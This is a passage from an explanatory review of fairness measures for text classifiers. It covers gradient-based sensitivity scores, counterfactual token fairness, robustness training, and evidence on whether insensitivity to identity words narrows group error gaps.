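The bound holds for every choice of v, so it isn't specific to gender. If L is 0.1, P is at most 0.1 whether the classifier responds only to "she" or only to "dentistry". Any classifier whose output changes slowly will have a low P. To illustrate the theorem, Krishna and colleagues simulated a classifier with a single feature and no protected attribute. P rose with L until L reached 0.1, where the limit stopped constraining the classifier.

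Dwork and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing people with a metric designed for the task. A regulator might impose the metric, or a civil rights organisation might propose it. Under such a metric, a man and a woman with the same qualifications could be nearly identical, so a classifier would have to treat them alike. Krishna and colleagues instead use an ordinary mathematical distance between feature vectors. For text, the distance between "she" and "he" then depends on where the embedding happens to place the two words.

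Both theorems show only that a classifier that is fair in a certain sense has a low P. An auditor needs to know whether a low P means that the classifier is fair, and the hair-length example shows that it may not.

### The comparison with human judgement

The evidence for the third link comes from an experiment. Krishna and colleagues trained one classifier on each dataset and picked 900 test texts that it had misclassified, because they expected to find more biased predictions among its mistakes. At least three crowd workers in the United States read each text and judged whether the classifier's prediction was biased, and the majority decided the label. The workers' instructions included an example of a biased prediction, in which the classifier labels a woman with 25 years of experience in data analytics as a nurse.

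The workers judged about 55% of the Bias in Bios predictions and 50% of the Jigsaw predictions to be biased. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43 for Bias in Bios and 0.47 for Jigsaw. Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

The researchers then calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the workers' labels. The baseline was a counterfactual test, which swaps the gendered words and adds up the changes in the class probabilities. Some versions of P also multiply the weights in v by the numbers in the word vectors, a technique from research on which words matter most to a prediction.

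| Measure | Bias in Bios | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|
| P with equal weights | 0.206 | 0.117 |
| Counterfactual baseline | 0.326 | 0.214 |
| P with gendered word list | 0.340 | 0.227 |
| P with gendered word list and word vectors | 0.363 | 0.295 |
| P with PSM | 0.397 | 0.358 |
| P with PSM and word vectors | 0.441 | 0.374 |

The PSM versions did best on both datasets, and ranking the six measures by mutual information instead of correlation gave the same order. The word list alone barely improved on the baseline, so most of the gain came from the PSM and the word vectors. Even the best correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.441 means P accounts for about 19% of the variation in the workers' labels, and 0.374 means about 14%. No measure could correlate very strongly with the labels, because the workers often disagreed with each other.

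Only part of the correlation comes from gender. With equal weights, P contains no information about which words are gendered, but its correlation on Bias in Bios was still 0.206, nearly half the best result. People were apparently somewhat more likely to see bias where the classifier was sensitive to its input in general.

The workers' judgments and P also depend on different things. The workers saw only the text and the prediction, so they could judge whether a mistake matched a stereotype but not whether the classifier had used gender to make it. P averages over all the occupations and doesn't depend on which one the classifier chose. If the classifier labels a female dentist as a nurse, P is the same as if the classifier had narrowly preferred "surgeon", but people would probably judge the two mistakes differently.

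Two details limit how far the result extends. First, Krishna and colleagues needed the true labels to find misclassified texts, and they did not test P on correct predictions, which would make up most of a classifier's output in everyday use. Second, the best version of P may not fit their definition. It multiplies the weights by numbers from word vectors, which can be negative, and they do not report rescaling the weights afterward. If they didn't, Theorem 2 does not cover this version.

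The result also depends heavily on the quality of the PSM. When Krishna and colleagues removed half of the texts about women from its training data, it recognised about 18% fewer of the women, and the correlation on Bias in Bios fell from 0.441 to 0.259, well below the baseline. They also tested each dataset with a PSM trained on the other, as a developer without gender labels might have to do. With the Jigsaw PSM, the correlation on Bias in Bios was 0.365, about the same as for the word list with word vectors. With the Bias in Bios PSM, the correlation on Jigsaw was only 0.238, compared with 0.295 for the word list. The researchers recommend the word list for anyone who can't train a strong PSM.

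### Can P compare classifiers?

Krishna and colleagues list several other limits. Their gender labels include only men and women, and they had not yet tested P on attributes such as race or nationality. P also requires access to a classifier's internal calculations, so journalists and other outsiders can't use it to investigate a company's system, as Maughan and colleagues note about their own version.

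They also warn that a single value of P is hard to interpret, and advise using it only to compare two models that have the same input features and classes. Maughan and Near, by contrast, had written that one cannot compare values of the original measure across trained models, because its scale depends on each model's architecture and weights. A sensitivity of 0.1 to gender may be low in a model whose other sensitivities are around 10, but high in another model.

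The hiring classifier shows how this could mislead. If a developer multiplied the number inside σ by ten, P would become ten times as high for applicants on the borderline and almost zero for those far from it. The average P could therefore change a lot, even though every hiring decision would stay the same.

The human study supports using P to pick out suspect predictions. It did not test the use that Krishna and colleagues recommend, because it compared predictions made by the same classifier.

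Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues later tested both uses with similar measures in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025, revised 2026). They examined 16 variants of methods that estimate how much each word contributes to a prediction. They fine-tuned BERT and prompted Qwen3, a more recent family of language models from Alibaba, to detect hate speech in comments that mention race, gender or religion. For each comment, they compared the highest contribution score of any identity word with how much the prediction changed when they swapped the comment's identity words for those of other groups.

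Within a single model, several of the methods were good at finding biased predictions. One measures the overall size of the gradient, which is the list of derivatives for all the numbers in a word's vector. For race, its correlation with the effect of the swaps was 0.50 in BERT and 0.32 in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. When Wang and colleagues instead averaged the derivatives, letting positive and negative values cancel out, the correlation was only 0.06 in both models. P avoids this cancellation because it takes absolute values.

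Ranking models worked less well. The researchers compared seven versions of BERT and four of Qwen3, most of which they had trained or instructed in ways meant to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by their average scores on identity words and checked the ranking against the average effect of swaps on new comments. Some scoring methods did well in some cases, including the size of the gradient for race and religion in BERT. But none consistently matched simply ranking the models by a swap test on a few hundred comments, which often took less computation too. Wang and colleagues suggest that methods for reducing bias also change how a model's scores behave, which makes the scores hard to compare between models.

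They tested related gradient scores, not P itself, and judged those scores by swap tests rather than human opinion. P might rank models better, since it can also give weight to words that aren't on any list. But its scale varies between models in the same way, and Krishna and colleagues offer no evidence that this variation is harmless.

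## Whether insensitivity to words makes a classifier fair

The 2021 and 2022 papers both treat insensitivity to certain words as a route to fairness. Neither sets out the whole argument, but robustness training can be expected to narrow error gaps between groups only if four things are true:

1. Identity words, such as "she" or "gay", are irrelevant to the correct label.
2. A classifier that learns to ignore synonym swaps also learns to ignore swaps of identity words.
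3. A classifier that is robust on the test texts is also robust on other texts.
4. A classifier that relies less on identity words has smaller gaps in its error rates.

The 2022 measure, P, doesn't need the assumption about synonyms, because it directly weights words that carry gender information. The other three assumptions must still hold for a low P to mean that a classifier makes mistakes about men and women equally often.

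### Are identity words irrelevant to the label?

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, proposed counterfactual token fairness and borrowed a method from robustness research to achieve it. Their ordinary toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. The method, *counterfactual logit pairing*, penalises such differences during training. For each comment, the classifier minimises

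J + λ · |g(x) − g(x′)|

where J is the ordinary loss, g(x) is the classifier's raw score for comment x, x′ is a copy with other identity words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 5, both sentences got 14%.

But some swaps should change the answer. "That's so gay" is a common insult online, and "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs *asymmetric counterfactuals*. Among toxic comments with identity words, they found 83 that the ordinary classifier caught and the λ = 5 classifier missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric counterfactuals. The λ = 5 classifier caught only 20 comments that the ordinary one missed, and none of those had asymmetric counterfactuals.

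They tried to avoid the problem by applying the penalty only to harmless comments, where a swap is less likely to change the correct label. This didn't help much. Training had made the vectors for different identity words so similar that the classifier could hardly tell them apart in toxic comments either. The average effect of a swap on toxic comments fell from 0.241 to 0.029.

Insensitivity also doesn't ensure that the classifier's answers are right. In another version, the researchers replaced every identity word on their training list with the same placeholder. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" then both scored 61%, above the 50% cut-off, so the classifier passed the swap test but wrongly flagged both sentences.

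The assumption is safer for occupations, since replacing "she" with "he" in a biography doesn't change what the person does for a living. But robustness training narrowed the gaps much more on Jigsaw, where identity words sometimes matter, than on Bias in Bios.

### Does robustness to synonyms carry over to identity words?

Insensitivity to some identity words carries over very little, even to other identity words. Garg and colleagues used 35 identity words in training and held out 12 for testing. With λ = 5, the average effect of a swap on harmless comments fell from 0.140 to 0.002 for the training words, but only from 0.091 to 0.076 for the held-out words.

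The placeholder also nearly doubled the difference between the scores of two similar sentences, for the same reason. "Jewish" was on the training list and "Christian" was not. The ordinary classifier scored "Some people are Jewish" at 28% and "Some people are Christian" at 4%. With the placeholder, the scores were 61% and 16%.

If making a classifier insensitive to "gay" barely reduces its sensitivity to similar words outside the training list, making it insensitive to swaps such as "film" for "movie" is unlikely to reduce its sensitivity to "he" and "she" by much. The 2021 results on Bias in Bios are consistent with this, because robustness training narrowed the gap much more once the researchers added gender swaps to the substitution sets.

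Attacks on robustly trained classifiers give similar evidence. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues attacked classifiers that label film review sentences in the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. On 100 sentences, IBP cut the success rate of Alzantot and colleagues' synonym attack against a CNN from 62% to 23%. IBP cut the success rate only from 71.0% to 64.4% for another attack, which used BERT to suggest replacements and wasn't limited to the synonym list used in training. But some of those successes weren't classifier errors. In one case, the attack replaced "bad" with "great", which should change the label.

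### Does robustness hold beyond the test set?

Zhang and colleagues also tested texts that a robustness certificate doesn't cover. They changed a few words in a test sentence to get another natural sentence, which could have a different meaning. Then they checked whether swapping a single synonym in the new sentence would flip the prediction.

One test sentence compared a film to a "bad high school production of grease". The researchers replaced "grease" with "musicals", and a robustly trained classifier rated the new sentence negative with 60% confidence. When they also replaced "bad" with "unhealthy", the classifier rated it positive with 67% confidence.

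For the IBP-trained CNN, they found such a nearby sentence for 96.0% of the 872 test sentences, after changing 1.3 words on average. The figure for an ordinary CNN was 99.8%, so IBP hardly helped by this test. The most robust of the four IBP-type models they tested, an LSTM (a network that reads a sentence word by word), still failed for 77.5% of sentences.

These rates overstate the problem somewhat. "Unhealthy" is a poor synonym for "bad" in a film review, and a classifier may be right to treat the two differently. Human annotators judged 100 of the constructed sentences and found that the synonym swap preserved the sentiment in 71% of cases, compared with 85% for the original sentences. A test sentence also counts as a failure if the search finds even one fragile neighbour. Group error rates depend on how a classifier performs on typical texts, so a classifier could be fragile near almost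 every sentence and still make mistakes about each group equally often.

The second half of the paper is more directly about fairness, because a small test set can also give a misleading picture of bias. The researchers took an ordinary sentiment classifier and kept only test sentences in which a gender swap changed the predicted probability by less than 0.005, so the classifier looked almost unbiased on them. They then generated many similar sentences by changing up to three words, and measured the average effect of the same swaps.

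Only two of the test sentences contained "actor". Replacing it with "actress" in those two made the prediction slightly more negative on average, but across the 141,780 sentences generated from them, the swap made predictions more positive. The reversal is less dramatic than it sounds, because the researchers had chosen the two sentences for how little the swap affected them, and all 141,780 are variations on the same two. Still, anyone who measures swap effects or P on a handful of texts could get even the direction of a bias wrong.

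### Does less reliance on identity words narrow the gaps?

Suppose a classifier labels someone a surgeon exactly when the word "chief" appears in their biography. It ignores pronouns, so swapping "she" and "he" never changes the label. If "chief" appears in the biographies of 40% of female surgeons and 80% of male surgeons, those percentages are also the classifier's true positive rates, and it recognises male surgeons at twice the rate of female surgeons despite ignoring pronouns.

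Suppose another classifier labels someone a surgeon if their biography uses "she" and contains "surgery", or uses "he" and contains "chief". If 70% of female surgeons' biographies contain "surgery" and 70% of male surgeons' biographies contain "chief", both true positive rates are 0.70, and equality of opportunity holds. But if a woman's biography contains "surgery" and not "chief", changing "she" to "he" throughout means the classifier no longer labels her a surgeon.

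Garg and colleagues make the same general point, that a text classifier can satisfy either counterfactual token fairness or equalized odds and completely fail the other. Whether the gaps narrow in practice depends on what caused them. If a filter wrongly flags comments about gay people because it treats "gay" as a sign of abuse, making it ignore the word should help, but this won't help if the gap comes from other words, as with "chief".

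Their own experiment had mixed results. With λ = 5, which eliminated the effect of swapping identity words, the average gap in false positive rates between comments with different identity words fell from 0.084 to 0.041, but the gap in true positive rates rose from 0.082 to 0.112. EOdds, which adds the two gaps together, would show a small improvement, from 0.166 to 0.153, even though the classifier's ability to catch abuse had come to vary more with the identity word. A much weaker penalty, λ = 0.05, only halved the effect of swaps but was better for equalized odds, narrowing both gaps, to 0.058 and 0.078.

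In a more recent test, Wang and colleagues tried several methods, including training BERT on comments from Civil Comments in which they had swapped the identity words and kept the labels. *Individual unfairness* in the table is the average change in predicted probability from swapping a comment's identity words. The other two rows give gaps between groups, calculated like FPED and TPED but without an "overall" group. All figures are in percentage points, before and after the training, and lower is better.

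| Measure | Race | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual unfairness | 3.17 → 0.50 | 0.66 → 0.50 | 1.27 → 0.90 |
| False positive gap | 0.50 → 5.88 | 0.03 → 2.00 | 5.77 → 5.67 |
| False negative gap | 10.04 → 18.45 | 11.98 → 7.57 | 30.90 → 24.12 |

For race, the training almost eliminated the effect of swaps, but both gaps between comments about Black and white people grew sharply. For gender, one gap widened and the other narrowed. For religion, all three measures improved.

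The result for race is unlikely to be a fluke. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, in eight set-ups across two datasets. The false positive gap for race widened in all eight and the false negative gap in seven. Wang and colleagues don't explain why, but one possibility is that the identity words had been offsetting other differences between the comments. For example, if the classifier that relies on "chief" had also raised the scores of biographies with "she", making it ignore pronouns would remove that increase and widen the gap.

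The researchers got better results when they penalised the classifier directly for relying on identity words. The false negative gap then shrank consistently for race, gender and religion. However, they chose the strength of the penalty separately for each fairness measure, based on accuracy and fairness on validation data. The gains may therefore come as much from this tuning as from the reduced reliance on identity words.

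They also tested whether models that rely less on identity words tend to have smaller group gaps, and found no correlation beyond chance. This is weaker evidence against a link than it seems, because the gaps on validation data didn't predict the gaps on test data either. The gap estimates may have been too noisy for any measure to predict.

### Calling insensitivity fairness

Some researchers define fairness as insensitivity to words, without linking it to error rates. Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, turned rows of the Adult census data into sentences and trained small language models to predict income. They first trained the word vectors so that gender words were almost in the same place. For each test sentence, they calculated how far the vectors could move without changing the prediction. If this distance covered the 50 nearest neighbours of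 both "male" and "female", swapping those words could not change the prediction, and the sentence counted towards the model's "fairness score".

A model with eight transformer layers scored 90% on 50 sentences, and one with ten layers scored 12%, although both were 88% accurate. The larger model's low score doesn't necessarily mean that gender affected its predictions more, since larger models are also harder to certify.

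Chen and colleagues report no error rates for men and women. They note that deleting gender words is not enough to make a model fair, because proxies remain. The same objection applies to their certificate, since occupation or working hours can still stand in for gender.

They also observe that models trained without gender words were only 82% to 83% accurate, and conclude that gender can play a legitimate role in the prediction. But on sentences where the certificate holds, changing the gender doesn't change the answer, so gender can't explain the certified model's higher accuracy there.

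An appendix reports a fairness score for a toxicity classifier, based on whether swapping one toxic word for another could change its answer. The test did not involve gender words. When the researchers added copies of toxic comments with synonyms swapped in to the training data, the score rose from 0% to 44% and accuracy stayed at 91%, though they had deliberately chosen a baseline that scored zero. The result suggests that synonym training makes a toxicity filter harder to evade, which is useful, but the score does not measure fairness between groups.

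### Evidence from outside text

Studies of tables and images can't show what happens with text, but they test the broader idea that robustness brings fairness. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, used the Adult data in its original table form and withheld each person's sex from the models. They attacked the models by slightly altering numbers such as age and working hours. They also trained some models on data altered this way, a method called *adversarial training*.

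Without adversarial training, the attack increased the statistical parity gap between men and women. The training removed 86% of the increase for a simple logistic model and 89% for a small neural network. But it hardly changed the gap on unaltered data, which fell from 18.95 to 18.48 percentage points for the logistic model and from 18.64 to 18.30 for the network.

The gap in true positive rates on unaltered data grew from 12.21 to 17.32 points for the logistic model and from 7.99 to 8.74 for the network. These figures are uncertain, because Rivas and Frank ran each model only three times and the results varied by several points. When they added an explicit limit on the parity gap during training, the parity gap fell by about half. The gap in true positive rates then reversed, and the models recognised a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men.

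In image recognition, adversarial training can create gaps between classes that barely existed before. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) used a standard set of small pictures with equal numbers in each class. Adversarial training raised the network's error rate from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats, but only from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars. They saw a similar pattern with randomized smoothing, the technique behind SAFER. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also found that adversarial training seems to widen differences between classes, and attributed them partly to classes that look alike.

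Xu and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for a simple case with two classes, one compact and one more spread out. An ordinary classifier already makes more mistakes on the spread-out class. A robust classifier must still classify an input correctly when it moves towards the other class, which has the same effect as pushing the two classes closer together. The best boundary then shifts further into the spread-out class, so errors rise there and fall in the compact one.

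Cats and cars are labels, not social groups, so these gaps do not violate equalized odds. A closer comparison with text treats "toxic" and "harmless" as the classes. If toxic comments are the harder class, this mechanism would make a robust filter flag fewer comments, as may have happened on Jigsaw.

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) cites further studies in which adversarial training widened gaps between classes, and others in which efforts to improve fairness made models easier to attack. The review deliberately covers only harmful interactions, so it can't show how often robustness and fairness conflict.

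The best theoretical case for a positive link concerns another kind of robustness. In *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, Makar and D'Amour (2022) studied what happens when the relationship between the label and the protected attribute changes after training. Suppose a classifier misses pneumonia in 10% of the women who have it and 20% of the men. It would miss 15% of cases at a hospital where half of the patients with pneumonia are men, and 19% at a hospital where 90% are men. A classifier that missed 15% in both groups would miss 15% at either hospital.

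They prove this more generally for *separation*, a strict form of equalized odds in which the scores of people with the same true label follow the same distribution in every group. A classifier that satisfies separation has the same average loss no matter how the mix of groups within each label changes. They also prove that the most accurate classifier with this kind of stability satisfies separation. In tests on chest X-rays, methods designed for this stability sometimes achieved separation better than methods designed to achieve it directly.

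Both proofs assume that the label and the protected attribute together produce the input, as pneumonia and sex both affect an X-ray. The second result also requires that the signs of the disease can be recovered from the image and do not depend on sex. Makar and D'Amour say this kind of assumption fails for heart conditions, which look very different on the electrocardiograms of children and adults.

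Bias in Bios fits the first assumption fairly well, since a person's occupation and gender both shape the biography. It fits the second less well if female surgeons describe their work differently from male ones. Jigsaw doesn't fit even the first assumption, because crowd workers read each comment before labelling it, so the text produced the label. The theory therefore can't explain why robustness training narrowed the gaps so much on Jigsaw. This would be true even if ignoring word swaps also made the classifiers more stable when the mix of groups changes, which nobody has shown.
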